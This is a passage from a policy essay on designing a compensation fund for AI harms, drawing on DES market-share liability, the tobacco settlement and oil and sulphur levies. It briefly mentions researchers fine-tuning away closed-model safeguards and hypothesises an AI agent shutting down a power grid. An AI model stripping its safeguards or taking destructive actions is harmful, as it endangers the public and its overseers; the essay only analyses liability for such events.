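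These arguments support collecting the levy from developers, because there are few of them and they can spread the cost across their customers. The fund should also keep a right to recover money from a deployer whose carelessness caused an accident. That would give deployers a reason to take care without making every hospital and airline pay the levy.

### Models that anyone can download

Prices can't do this when the developer has no customers. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, which is one whose weights the developer has published. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would be strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years of release. If C published a model in January 2027, it would be liable for an attack in December 2031. Its liability for an attack in February 2032 is less certain,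 because the bill also makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and doesn't state whether the five-year clause limits that rule.

A levy could cover the same five years, so if the model's expected harm is $20 million a year, C would pay $100 million at release. Charging at release is better for safety than charging each year, because C can do little about the model afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a company that runs its own model can fix it for everyone at once, but a fix for an open-weight model works only if other developers install it. Paying at release also prevents C from escaping later payments by going out of business.

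When one company modifies another's model, the fund must decide who pays for any added risk. Suppose a start-up retrains C's model for laboratory work, and this raises the expected harm from $20 million a year to $50 million. If each company pays for what it added, C owes $20 million and the start-up $30 million. The Shapley value would split the additional $30 million equally, so C would owe $35 million and the start-up $15 million. Under the ARCH Act, C would probably be liable for the full $50 million if the retraining was foreseeable, since the start-up isn't a frontier developer.

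All these figures depend on how many people use the model, which C doesn't know. Requests to a closed model pass through its developer's servers or those of a few cloud partners. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may sit unused while another serves millions of people. Cloud companies could report how much their customers use the open models they host, but the count would miss criminals who run a copy on their own machines. Developers often can't demand reports from users either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that permissive licences grant broad rights to use, modify and pass on a model, which leaves little room for conditions.

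Many people in the industry would object that a levy would end open release. A closed developer can add the levy to its prices, but an open developer earns nothing from copies that other people run. Suppose releasing a model openly would bring the public $500 million in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm, while the developer would earn $60 million from related services. The release would benefit society overall, but a levy equal to the expected harm would leave the developer with a $40 million loss, so it would keep the model closed.

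According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, issued a statement in July 2026 that dealt mainly with the benefits of open models. They argued that these models increase competition and help defenders against cyberattacks. Several of them would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, for example, would sell more chips. But they conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

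*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more specifically against singling out open models, because researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models by retraining them. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could pay to fine-tune. The paper would place liability on companies that deploy modified models and on people who misuse them. This works for victims when the culprit is a company with assets, but it does much less for people harmed by anonymous criminals, and those victims are the most likely to need a fund. One example of such misuse is the creation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for which modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

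Exempting open models completely would be a mistake. The best of them trail closed models in hacking ability by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the fund would leave out models almost as dangerous as the ones it charged for. A closed developer could also avoid the levy by publishing its model's weights, which would usually increase the danger.

If a government values open release, it could give C a fixed grant of $50 million toward its levy. C would then gain $10 million by publishing, and the fund for victims would still be full. C would also still have a reason to make the model safer, because the grant wouldn't shrink if the risk did.

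### Companies that are abroad or gone

Many open-weight developers are Chinese. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but a fund limited to American developers would leave out the makers of many widely used models.

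The ARCH Act applies to foreign developers whenever a resident of the state suffers the harm or someone can access the model from within the state, but collecting money from them is harder than bringing them under the law. A government can make payment a condition of doing business in its market, and a foreign company with many paying customers there would probably pay. A company that only publishes weights, and has no office or bank account in the country, could ignore a demand for payment.

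An AI fund could charge cloud companies for the foreign models they host, much as the oil fund charges the companies that receive oil rather than the owners of the foreign ships that carry it. The AI fund would still collect nothing for copies that people run on their own machines.

Someone has to pay for the orphan share, which is the expected harm from developers that can't be charged. Suppose foreign developers in this position add $2 billion a year to the $10 billion of expected harm from A to D. If A to D cover it in proportion to their own risk, each levy rises by a fifth, and D pays $4.8 billion instead of $4 billion. The four would be paying for harm they can't prevent, and their prices would rise while their foreign competitors' prices did not. Funding the orphan share from general taxation would avoid both problems, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that private companies had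 created.

Bankruptcies and sales leave similar gaps. If another company buys the whole of D, it should inherit D's levy along with D's other debts. But D might go bankrupt and sell only its model, to a company that has never trained one. The ARCH Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a large training run *and* develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. On a literal reading, the buyer fails the first condition, and D may fail the second if it has no other model. A fund should use the wider definition in the institute's product liability bill, which has "or" instead of "and" and so would cover both companies.

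Some harms surface long after the company responsible has closed. The ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The Paris Convention generally allows ten years for property claims, and many of its members now allow thirty for personal injury because radiation can cause illness decades later. An AI fund would be safest charging developers in the year they create the risk and keeping the money until claims arrive.

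### An international fund

Because harm from AI can cross borders, an international fund would be the natural solution. Tran lists elements that might be combined: strict liability, pooled compensation, channelling liability to a suitable company, and risk-sharing between countries. She proposes no specific institution, because she thinks the political obstacles are too great for a detailed design to be useful yet.

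Her main precedent is again nuclear. Under the Paris Convention and a supplementary agreement, the operator's insurance pays at least the first €700 million, the country where the plant stands adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. The total of at least €1.5 billion is a small fraction of the $100 billion loss from D's grid failure, so an AI version would need far larger contributions.

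Tran also describes an international scheme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, which paid without proof of fault and operated even in countries with weak courts. Governments had a strong reason to support it because they wanted everyone vaccinated quickly. She doubts that they would be as willing to support a similar scheme for AI, where private companies take most of the profits and a public guarantee might leave taxpayers with the losses.

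Countries would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how much cover to require. A high requirement could exclude poorer countries, while letting each country set its own would leave victims with very different protection. The nuclear treaties left gaps in protection. China joined neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention, and because the two ran separately until the late 1980s, victims in a country that belonged to one had no automatic claim over an accident in a country that belonged to the other.

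The rivalry between the United States and China is the largest obstacle to an international fund. Each has an incentive to protect its own developers and let other countries bear some of the risk, and neither is likely to share its companies' safety records with the other. A country could set up a national fund without a treaty by charging developers for access to its market, and other countries could later copy its rules.

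### Why membership has to be compulsory

Developers could set up a fund among themselves without waiting for a law, but the companies that most need a fund, or are most able to support it, would have reasons to stay out.

Suppose that A to D set up a voluntary fund in which each member pays an equal share of the members' total expected harm, or $2.5 billion. A's expected harm is only $1 billion and C's is $2 billion, so both leave. The total expected harm is now $7 billion, and B and D owe $3.5 billion each. B's expected harm is $3 billion, so unless it will pay $500 million extra for certainty, it leaves too. This process, which insurers call adverse selection, leaves only D in the fund.

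An equal levy drives away safe developers such as A. Charging by risk would avoid this, because A would pay only $1 billion, but D would then owe $4 billion a year. If D stays out, its expected bill from lawsuits is only $1.6 billion, so it has no reason to join. The fund then loses the member whose victims are most likely to need it, since D is dangerous and could never pay for the damage it might do.

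Mistaken beliefs make this worse. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, because a company that sees less danger will build faster. Such a company would also think the levy too high. He therefore recommends compulsory insurance, which would turn a distant and uncertain cost into a definite one that every developer must pay now.

Compulsory membership also helps a fund enforce its safety rules. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. One of the industry's mutual insurers requires its members to belong to the institute. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A developer that could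 resign from the fund would have much less to fear from such a warning.

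## Splitting by market share when the responsible model is unknown

Even a fund with the right members will receive claims that nobody can trace to one of them. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice, uses it to empty his mother's bank account and disappears. Nobody can tell from the recording whose model made it. The fund can pay the mother, but it still has to charge the loss to somebody. Some American courts have handled a similar problem with market-share liability, which splits damages among manufacturers by their share of sales when nobody can identify who made the harmful product.

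### The DES cases

The rule comes from lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic version of the hormone estrogen. British researchers invented it in 1937 and never patented it. American doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages from 1947 until 1971, when the Food and Drug Administration banned that use. An estimated 1.5 million to 3 million women took it. Some of their daughters developed cancer of the vagina or cervix, but only after at least ten years.

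By then the daughters had little hope of finding out which company's pills their mothers had taken. Between 200 and 300 companies had made the drug, all to the same formula, and pharmacists usually filled prescriptions with whatever they had in stock. The makers sold to wholesalers and kept no records of patients. Nearly all the early cases failed because the daughters could not prove which company had caused the harm, as the law usually required.

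In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California rejected three existing ways around that requirement. The first came from a 1948 case about two hunters who carelessly fired towards the same man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye, so the court held each hunter liable for all the damages unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. The second applied to companies that had agreed on a harmful plan, but the judges thought the DES makers had only copied one another. The third came from a case about exploding blasting caps, in which six manufacturers made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association.

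The hunters' rule and the blasting-cap rule both suit a small group of defendants. They fit the DES case poorly because about 200 companies had made the drug and only five were before the court, so quite possibly none of the five had made the pills in question. Frontier AI is closer to the blasting-cap case because it has few developers. If the voice clone could only have come from A, B, C or D, and all four had been careless, a court might hold each of them liable for the whole loss. The victim would be compensated, but the four developers would still need a way to divide the loss among themselves.

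For DES, the judges devised a new rule under which a daughter must sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. They set no percentage, although an article they discussed had suggested 75 to 80 percent. Each maker pays according to its share of the market unless it proves it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff's birth.

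A company will often pay for injuries it did not cause, but over many cases the errors should roughly cancel out. Suppose a company sold 20 percent of all DES, and 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of harm. Its pills probably injured about 200 of them, causing about $200 million of harm. If it pays 20 percent of the damages in every case, it also pays $200 million.

The court split four to three. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. This objection is serious in a lawsuit, where a defendant is supposed to answer for what it did to the person suing, but it matters less for a compensation fund, which charges companies for the total harm they cause.

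### Charging for risk instead of sales

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals divided liability by each company's share of the national market. Nearly 500 similar suits were pending in New York, and the judges wanted a rule that was easy to apply. California had tried using smaller markets and spent years litigating them before it also settled on national figures.

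New York also held a company liable even if it could prove that its pills had not harmed the plaintiff. A maker whose pills had a memorable shape could sometimes prove this, but it had exposed the public to as much danger as its rivals had. The New York rule therefore charges each company for the risk it created for the public. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, thought it wrong to make a company pay when it could prove that it had not caused the harm.

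Wisconsin had already moved further away from sales as the measure in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984), which introduced the risk-contribution theory. Each company pays in proportion to the risk of injury it created for the plaintiff. Market share is one piece of evidence of that risk. A jury can also consider whether the company tested the drug, warned of its dangers, or kept selling it after the company should have known about them.

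The New York Court of Appeals called this "the most refined approach" but rejected it because juries in hundreds of cases would each have to assess scores of companies and might reach inconsistent results. A fund could avoid much of this by estimating each developer's risk once a year and using the same figures for every claim.

In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), Wisconsin's Supreme Court extended the theory to lead paint. Thomas, who suffered from lead poisoning, had lived in houses built in 1900 and 1905. The paint could have dated from any time before a 1978 ban, and he could not tell who had made the white lead pigment in it. The court let him take the pigment makers to trial. If he proved that the pigment had injured him, each maker would have to prove that it had not sold any at the relevant time or in the relevant area. Missing records would count against the maker.

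Wisconsin's legislature effectively overruled the decision in 2011. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021), the legislature left a narrow exception for victims who have no other remedy and whose injuries come from chemically and physically identical products in generic packaging. About 170 lawsuits had relied on the theory. Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment, which a federal appeals court reversed in 2021.

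A "strong plurality" of courts have rejected market-share liability for abandoning the principle that a defendant must have caused the harm, according to *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*. Page's *Write This Down* surveys the cases and finds that even the courts that accept the rule disagree about how it works. Alabama has passed a law that requires plaintiffs to prove who made the particular product that hurt them, as Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* reports. These refusals wouldn't stop a legislature from setting up a fund and writing its own formula into the statute, but they suggest that developers would fight hard against paying for harm that nobody has connected to them.

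### When sales are a fair measure of risk

Courts that confine the rule to DES often explain that other products are not fungible, meaning interchangeable. Rostron's *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), which the Wisconsin judges used in the lead paint case, separates three meanings of the word: products can do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk per unit. When products do the same job or look the same, a victim may be unable to tell which company's product hurt her. But dividing compensation by sales is fair only if each unit carries the same risk.

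The reason is simple arithmetic. If developer *i* sells *qᵢ* units and each unit causes average harm *hᵢ*, its share of the total harm is:

*qᵢhᵢ* / (*q*₁*h*₁ + *q*₂*h*₂ + … + *qₙhₙ*)

If *h* is the same for every developer, it cancels out and leaves each developer's share of sales. If *h* differs, splitting by sales overcharges safer developers and undercharges more dangerous ones.

Even DES meets this condition only if market share is measured in milligrams. Each milligram carried the same risk, but the pills came in different strengths, so counting pills would have overcharged a company that sold weak ones. Lead pigment is a harder case because manufacturers used three chemical formulas. The Wisconsin judges decided that the differences didn't matter, since lead was the poison in all three. A New York appeals court refused to apply market-share liability to lead pigment, partly because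 lead paint is not fungible, according to Lexplug's summary of *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*.

Some scholars think AI models are similar enough for market-share liability to apply. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that it suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may appear only years later. She also thinks it would encourage companies to track the products they release. She argues on moral grounds that companies that learn from one another and follow the same safety standards share responsibility when one of them releases a flawed product.

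Some evidence suggests that models make similar mistakes. *Three Ceilings (2026)* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of data, two models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. But two models can make the same kinds of mistake while one makes them ten times as often. Developers also choose their own safeguards, which determine much of the harm that criminals can do.

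Suppose fraudsters use voice clones to steal $100 million, and the clones could have come from any of three developers. Developer P has 60 percent of the industry's use, Q has 30 percent and R has 10 percent. Safeguards fail on 1 percent of requests for fraudulent clones at P and Q, and on 10 percent at R. If fraudsters choose among the models in the same proportions as everyone else, 1,000 attempts lead to 19 successful frauds, and 10 of those come from R.

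| Developer | Share of use | Failure rate | Frauds per 1,000 attempts | Pays by use ($m) | Pays by risk ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 1% | 6 | 60 | 31.6 |
| Q | 30% | 1% | 3 | 30 | 15.8 |
| R | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 52.6 |

R causes more than half of the harm but pays only a tenth of the bill under the market-share rule, which also gives it little reason to improve. If R cut its failure rate to 5 percent, it would prevent five of the 19 frauds and $26.3 million in harm. R would save the full amount under the risk rule, but only $2.6 million under the market-share rule, because P and Q would receive most of the benefit.

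The risk rule needs good estimates, though. If R's failure rate were really 20 percent, R would owe $69 million of the $100 million. The assumption about where fraudsters go matters even more. If they heard that R's safeguards were weak and sent half of their requests there, dividing the rest between P and Q in the usual proportions, R's share would rise to 91 percent with failure rates unchanged. Ordinary customers' choices reveal little about where fraudsters go, so the fund would have to estimate how often people attempt to misuse each model.

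Rostron recommends that courts use other information when products are not equally dangerous and sales would be a misleading measure of risk. He considers how this might work for vaccines, guns, asbestos, and collisions between spacecraft and orbital debris. For AI, the obvious addition is a risk score for each model.

### Who pays for the missing companies

Suppose R goes bankrupt before it pays its $52.6 million. The unpaid amount is another orphan share, so either the victims go without the money or someone else has to pay it.

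In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that each DES maker owes only its own market share, no matter how many other makers are missing, so the victim bears the orphan shares. The court rejected joint liability, which lets a victim collect the entire sum from any one defendant, because a company with a tiny market share could then owe everything simply because it had money. It also rejected a milder proposal to enlarge the remaining companies' shares until they covered the full loss.

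If the same approach applied to the risk shares in the voice-clone example, the victims would collect $47.4 million of their $100 million. If P and Q had to cover R's part in proportion to their own risk, P would owe $66.7 million and Q $33.3 million, each more than twice what it owed before.

The same shortfall occurs when a user without money shares the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim (2026)* gave mock jurors an example in which the company that deployed an AI system bears 30 percent of the fault and a penniless user bears 70 percent. If each is liable only for its own share of the fault, a blameless victim with $100,000 of damage gets $30,000. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow joint liability among the companies in a model's supply chain, but this helps only after someone identifies the model.

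Washington State's courts presume that all the DES makers in a case have equal market shares, but each maker can try to prove that its share was smaller. If one of four makers proves a share of 10 percent, the other three owe 30 percent each. If all four prove their shares, the victim bears any shortfall from 100 percent. A similar presumption could be useful for AI because it would penalise developers that can't document how much people used their models, by making them cover part of the shortfall.

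In the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing asbestos dust under several careless employers. Doctors could not establish which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed a worker to claim from any employer that had materially increased the risk.

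That left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* in May 2006, the Lords decided that each should pay only for its share of the risk, judged mainly by how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. This is close to Wisconsin's theory, but it starts from exposure instead of sales. Many of the employers had closed long ago, however. A worker who had spent ten years under similar conditions with each of three employers, two of them now insolvent and uninsured, would receive only a third of his damages.

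Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, the worker can recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which may then seek contributions from the others, usually based on length of exposure. So the Act still split liability among employers by a rough measure of risk, but it moved the orphan share from the worker to the solvent employer.

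Some workers could find neither a former employer nor its insurer. Since 2014 a statutory scheme has paid many of them, using a levy on the companies that now sell employers' liability insurance. Each insurer contributes according to its current share of that market, whether or not it ever insured the employer concerned. The scheme is a rare example of a fund that splits orphan shares by market share. The levy gives insurers no incentive to prevent the exposure, but no levy could, because the exposure happened decades ago.

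An AI fund should follow Parliament in not leaving victims with the orphan share, since protecting them is the fund's main purpose. But it need not place the whole burden on whichever company survives, as the Act does. Splitting that burden among the surviving developers according to risk would be fairer.

### The tobacco settlement

American cigarette makers have used market share to divide much larger sums. In November 1998, the four biggest manufacturers settled claims by 46 states for the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. The settlement divides each year's main payment among the four by how many cigarettes each ships in the United States that year, and the total rises and falls with their combined shipments.

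The DES courts tried to determine each company's share of the market at the time of the harm. The tobacco settlement bases payments on current sales, so a company that loses customers passes part of the bill for past smoking to its growing competitors. The payments resemble a tax on each cigarette, and smokers pay much of it through higher prices. Shipments are easy to audit, but a company would pay no less if it made its cigarettes less harmful.

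The settlement is more useful as a guide to handling companies that don't join. Smaller manufacturers that had not signed could have undercut the four big ones, so the settlement gave the smaller ones an incentive to join. A company that signed within 90 days owed nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share or 125 percent of its 1997 share, whichever was larger.

States also passed laws requiring companies that refused to join the settlement to put a set amount for each cigarette into an escrow account. The amount rose from about one cent to nearly two, before adjusting for inflation. The money would be available if a state later won a claim against the company, and whatever remained would go back to the company after 25 years. If members lost market share to outsiders because of the settlement, they could reduce their payments to any state that had not diligently enforced its escrow law,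 which gave each state a financial reason to enforce it against the outsiders.

The first escrow laws let a company recover any deposit above the amount that the state would have received if the company had joined. Since each state's share of the national payments was small, a company that sold all its cigarettes in a few states could get most of its deposits back. The states later changed their laws to close this loophole. An AI fund could use a similar arrangement for non-member developers with customers in its market, as long as the deposits reflected risk and the refund rules had no similar loophole.

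### How often an AI harm is really untraceable

Market share is useful only when nobody can find the responsible model, and in many AI accidents the model will be easy to find. When D's agent shuts down the power grid, the power company knows whose agent it bought. A person harmed by a chatbot's medical advice usually has an account and a record of the conversation.

These cases may still be hard to judge. Harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* explains, and several companies may have helped develop the model. Market-share liability doesn't help here because the model that caused the harm is known, and the dispute is over how much each company contributed to the harm.

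The model is more likely to be unknown when a stranger uses AI to hurt someone, because the victim sees only the result. The developer may still have a record. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, describe Synthesia, a company that keeps a record of every video its system makes and adds a watermark with information about where and how it was made. They suggest that other companies could link each image to a registered account or an internet address. A fund could send a fraudulent recording to all its members and ask them to search their records for a match.

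Three kinds of case would remain. Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. Some harms, such as Lior's example of harm from AI-assisted gene editing, appear only after developers have deleted their records. And people can edit a file or remove its watermark. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that determined or sophisticated users will get around such safeguards, but expect the extra effort to deter most casual users. Nobody knows how common these cases are, and a fund would have to find out from the claims it receives.

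AI developers can make it easier to identify the model responsible for a harm, because they can decide now whether to add watermarks and how long to keep records. This is an important difference from DES, whose makers could do little to help a daughter identify them decades later. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat a tool that makes untraceable sexual deepfakes of real people as defective, and would protect companies that build in tracing and limit the use of real people's likenesses. But a victim can sue over that defect only if she knows which tool made the image, and a company that adds no watermark may be the hardest to identify.

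A fund can close that gap by making developers prove that their models were not involved. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows (2026)* cites two American precedents for acting without full proof of cause. Under the Superfund law on polluted land, each contributing company is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. The federal vaccine injury fund pays about 60 percent of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

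For AI, this argues for California's approach to innocence over New York's. Suppose P keeps complete records and can show that none of the voice clones came from its model. The fund would drop P and divide the $100 million between Q and R in proportion to their risk, so Q would pay $23.1 million and R $76.9 million. P would save $31.6 million, which gives it a strong reason to keep good records, and Q would now want to keep them too. New York refused such exemptions because a pill's shape was a matter of luck, but that reason mostly doesn't apply to developers, who can choose what records to keep.

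The exemption has to be hard to abuse. P holds the records and could delete the ones that incriminate it, so the fund would need to set a minimum period for keeping them, inspect them, and treat any gap as evidence against P. Failing to find the recording in P's records is also weak proof if the fraudster altered it. P should be exempt only if its records are complete and its search method reliably finds edited copies.

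## Choosing the volume on which the levy is charged

The courts in the DES cases could measure sales in milligrams, and the tobacco settlement uses the number of cigarettes. AI has no equally obvious unit. The quantity a fund chooses, its volume measure, could be the computing power behind a model, the text it processes, the money it earns or the number of people who use it. Each choice would divide contributions among developers differently.

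Suppose the fund needs $1 billion next year for ordinary claims, leaving aside catastrophes such as D's grid failure. A accounts for 50 percent of the industry's volume, B for 30 percent, C for 15 percent and D for 5 percent. If every unit is charged at the same rate, A owes $500 million, B $300 million, C $150 million and D $50 million. These amounts are easy to check, but D owes $50 million whether its models are the safest or the most dangerous. The fund can correct for this by multiplying each developer's volume by a risk score. It still needs a good volume measure, because any error in the volume also affects the risk-adjusted figure.

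### Oil that arrives by sea

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds have charged by volume for more than 45 years and have handled over 150 incidents, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). After a tanker spill, the shipowner pays first, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship to about £92 million. The 1992 Fund can then raise the total to as much as £208 million. A Supplementary Fund increases that maximum to about £767 million in the countries that have joined it. Britannia P&I's *IOPC Funds Amended Guidance for Members States on definition of Ship* (2026) gives these limits in special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

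The money for both funds comes from the companies that receive the oil. A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a year that was shipped by sea to a member country. The governing bodies decide how much money they need and divide it by the total tonnage to get a charge per tonne. According to the IOPC Funds (2025), contributors owed four such charges by 1 March 2026.

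| Charge | Total (£m) | Year of oil receipts used | Pence per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs and small claims | 8 | 2024 | 0.55 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, June 2024 | 15 | 2023 | 1.04 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, June 2018 | 6.5 | 2017 | 0.42 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, February 2023 | 5 | 2022 | 0.35 |

A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of those years would owe about £236,000.

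For each large spill, the fund charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the accident, so no company can shrink its share afterwards. In March 2014, companies were still paying for the *Prestige*, a tanker that broke up off Spain in 2002, based on the oil they had received in 2001. The fund returns any money it doesn't need. It collected £118 million for the *Erika* spill of 1999 and later gave back £51.2 million.

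Tonnes of oil are easy to count because terminals measure what comes ashore, and the buyer, the seller and the customs office usually keep records too. If a company ships the same oil to one port and then on to another, the fund counts it twice, which makes sense because either voyage could end in a spill.

The reports reach the fund through governments, which is a weak point. The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* records that the tonnages behind the 2026 charges include estimates as well as reported figures, and that governments' duty to submit reports was on the agenda in November 2025. A government owes a company's unpaid charge only if it has volunteered to take on that liability.

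The per-tonne charge does not vary with safety. Suppose one refinery hires modern, well-run tankers and another hires the cheapest it can find. If each receives 10 million tonnes a year, both owe £236,000. Even a charge that varied with the quality of the ship would probably change little at this level, because the four charges come to 2.4 pence a tonne and a tonne of crude sells for hundreds of pounds.

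The oil system relies on the shipowner's own liability to encourage care. Owners of tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes must insure against that liability, according to the IOPC Funds (2025), and an insurer can charge more for a badly run ship. Shipowners' insurers and the 1992 Fund also monitor how the cost of claims is divided between the two industries. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* explains that their agreement provides for corrective measures if a review finds that either side has borne more than 60 percent of that cost.

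An AI fund could copy this order of payment. The developer whose model caused an accident would pay up to a limit, and a levy on the whole industry would cover the rest. Each developer would then have a reason to take care even if the levy did not depend on safety.

Oil receipts are spread over many companies and countries. India, the largest receiver, accounted for 17 percent of the 1992 Fund's total in 2024, according to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026). In the Supplementary Fund's early years, Japan received nearly a third of the oil, so a temporary rule capped any country's contributions at 20 percent and companies elsewhere made up the difference. The cap lapsed in 2010. AI developers might ask for a similar cap, since A has half the volume. With a 40 percent cap, A would owe $400 million instead of $500 million. The other developers would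 owe more even though their risk had not increased, with B owing $360 million, C $180 million and D $60 million.

### American taxes on barrels and vaccine doses

The United States never joined the international funds. Its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund relies mainly on a tax that refineries and importers pay on each barrel of oil. The international funds decide how much they need and then calculate the rate, whereas Congress sets the rate, which was 9 cents a barrel from 2017, and the US fund receives whatever the tax raises. Oil companies know in advance what they will owe, but the fund depends on Congress to renew the tax. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006, and the last extension before 2026 ran only to the end of 2025.

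Manufacturers pay the federal vaccine injury fund 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. When the tax began in 1988, Congress tried to match it to the expected cost of injuries, charging $4.56 for a dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine.

In 1997 Congress introduced a flat rate for each disease a vaccine prevents. Anyone can work out the levy from the label, but the number of diseases is a poor guide to how often a vaccine injures people. The levy on the whooping cough combination was almost 16 times the levy on polio vaccine under the old rates, and is three times as much under the flat rate. A manufacturer that makes a safer version of the same vaccine pays no less.

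### Japan's levy on sulphur

Japan chose a volume measure much closer to the harm. Its 1973 law on pollution-related health damage charged factories and power stations for the sulphur oxides they emitted. The money went to people with asthma, chronic bronchitis and similar diseases who had lived or worked long enough in a badly polluted area. They didn't have to prove which factory had made them ill. Matsuno and Ueta's *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan* reports that between 8,000 and 9,000 plants paid the levy, which covered 80 percent of the cost, and that a tax on motor vehicles covered the rest.

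Each year, the government estimated how much compensation it would have to pay and divided the factories' share by their total emissions in the previous calendar year. Suppose that share is ¥100 billion and the factories emitted a billion cubic metres of sulphur oxides the year before. The average charge is ¥100 per cubic metre. If the factories halve their emissions but the patients still need the same compensation, the charge rises to ¥200.

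Japan's levy followed this pattern. Emissions fell from the early 1970s, and by 1981 nearly 99 percent of monitoring points met the national standard for sulphur oxides. Compensation did not fall with emissions, because lung damage builds up over years and a scheme tends to attract more applicants as it becomes better known. Matsuno and Ueta report that in 1987 factories in the polluted areas paid between 741 and 1,877 yen per kilogram of sulphur dioxide, compared with 339 yen under Sweden's sulphur tax in 1991.

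The high rate was unfair to the companies still emitting, since part of it paid for damage that others had done. The government also charged nothing for factories' nitrogen oxides, which probably harmed people's health too. Plants in polluted areas paid an average of nine times the rate charged elsewhere, because officials wanted them to pay at least half of the total cost. But these plants cut their emissions faster than the others, and their share eventually fell to about a third.

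Economists disagree about whether the levy helped to clean the air. Imura (1988) attributes the improvement of the 1970s to strict regulation, but argues that the rising rate gave companies a reason to cut emissions further in the 1980s. Matsuno and Ueta tested the levy's incentive by comparing its rate with the cost of cleaner fuel and equipment. With only the levy as an incentive, the largest power station near Osaka would have emitted about 15 cubic metres of sulphur oxides per kilolitre of oil in 1975. It actually emitted 0.95, because its owner had signed a stricter agreement with the local government. Matsuno and Ueta found that the levy probably did influence smaller plants after 1980, when the rate was higher, clean fuel cost little extra and the rules on them were looser.

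This weakens the case for replacing safety rules with a levy. It also shows a problem with claims that arrive long after the activity that caused them. If AI harms surface slowly, a new developer could pay for injuries from models that its competitors released before it existed.

Japan stopped accepting new air pollution patients in 1988 but kept the levy to compensate existing ones. The Environmental Restoration and Conservation Agency still collects it, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *The charge for pollution load*. Part of what companies now pay is based on their emissions from 1982 to 1986, which they can no longer reduce.

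Sulphur also differs from AI use because the government wants factories to emit less of it. A developer that processes less text may only have lost customers, some of whom were using the model for something valuable.

### Decades of past emissions

Vermont and New York also tried to charge companies for past activity. Their 2024 climate superfund laws would make large fossil fuel companies pay for flood defences and other protection against climate change. Each company's share depends on the greenhouse gas emissions from the fuel it extracted or refined. The Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* covers emissions from 1995 to 2024 and applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes in that period.

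Vermont officials multiply each company's fuel volumes by the federal government's standard emissions factors to get its emissions in tonnes, then divide this figure by the total for all fossil fuels. The Conservation Law Foundation's *How a Climate Superfund Works* quotes a hypothetical case in which Vermont's costs are $3 billion and Chevron, responsible for 3 percent of emissions, owes $90 million. The state treasurer has to estimate the real costs, and Vermont has moved the deadline for that estimate from January 2026 to January 2027 (Counsel Stack, *Vermont § 599c*, 2026).

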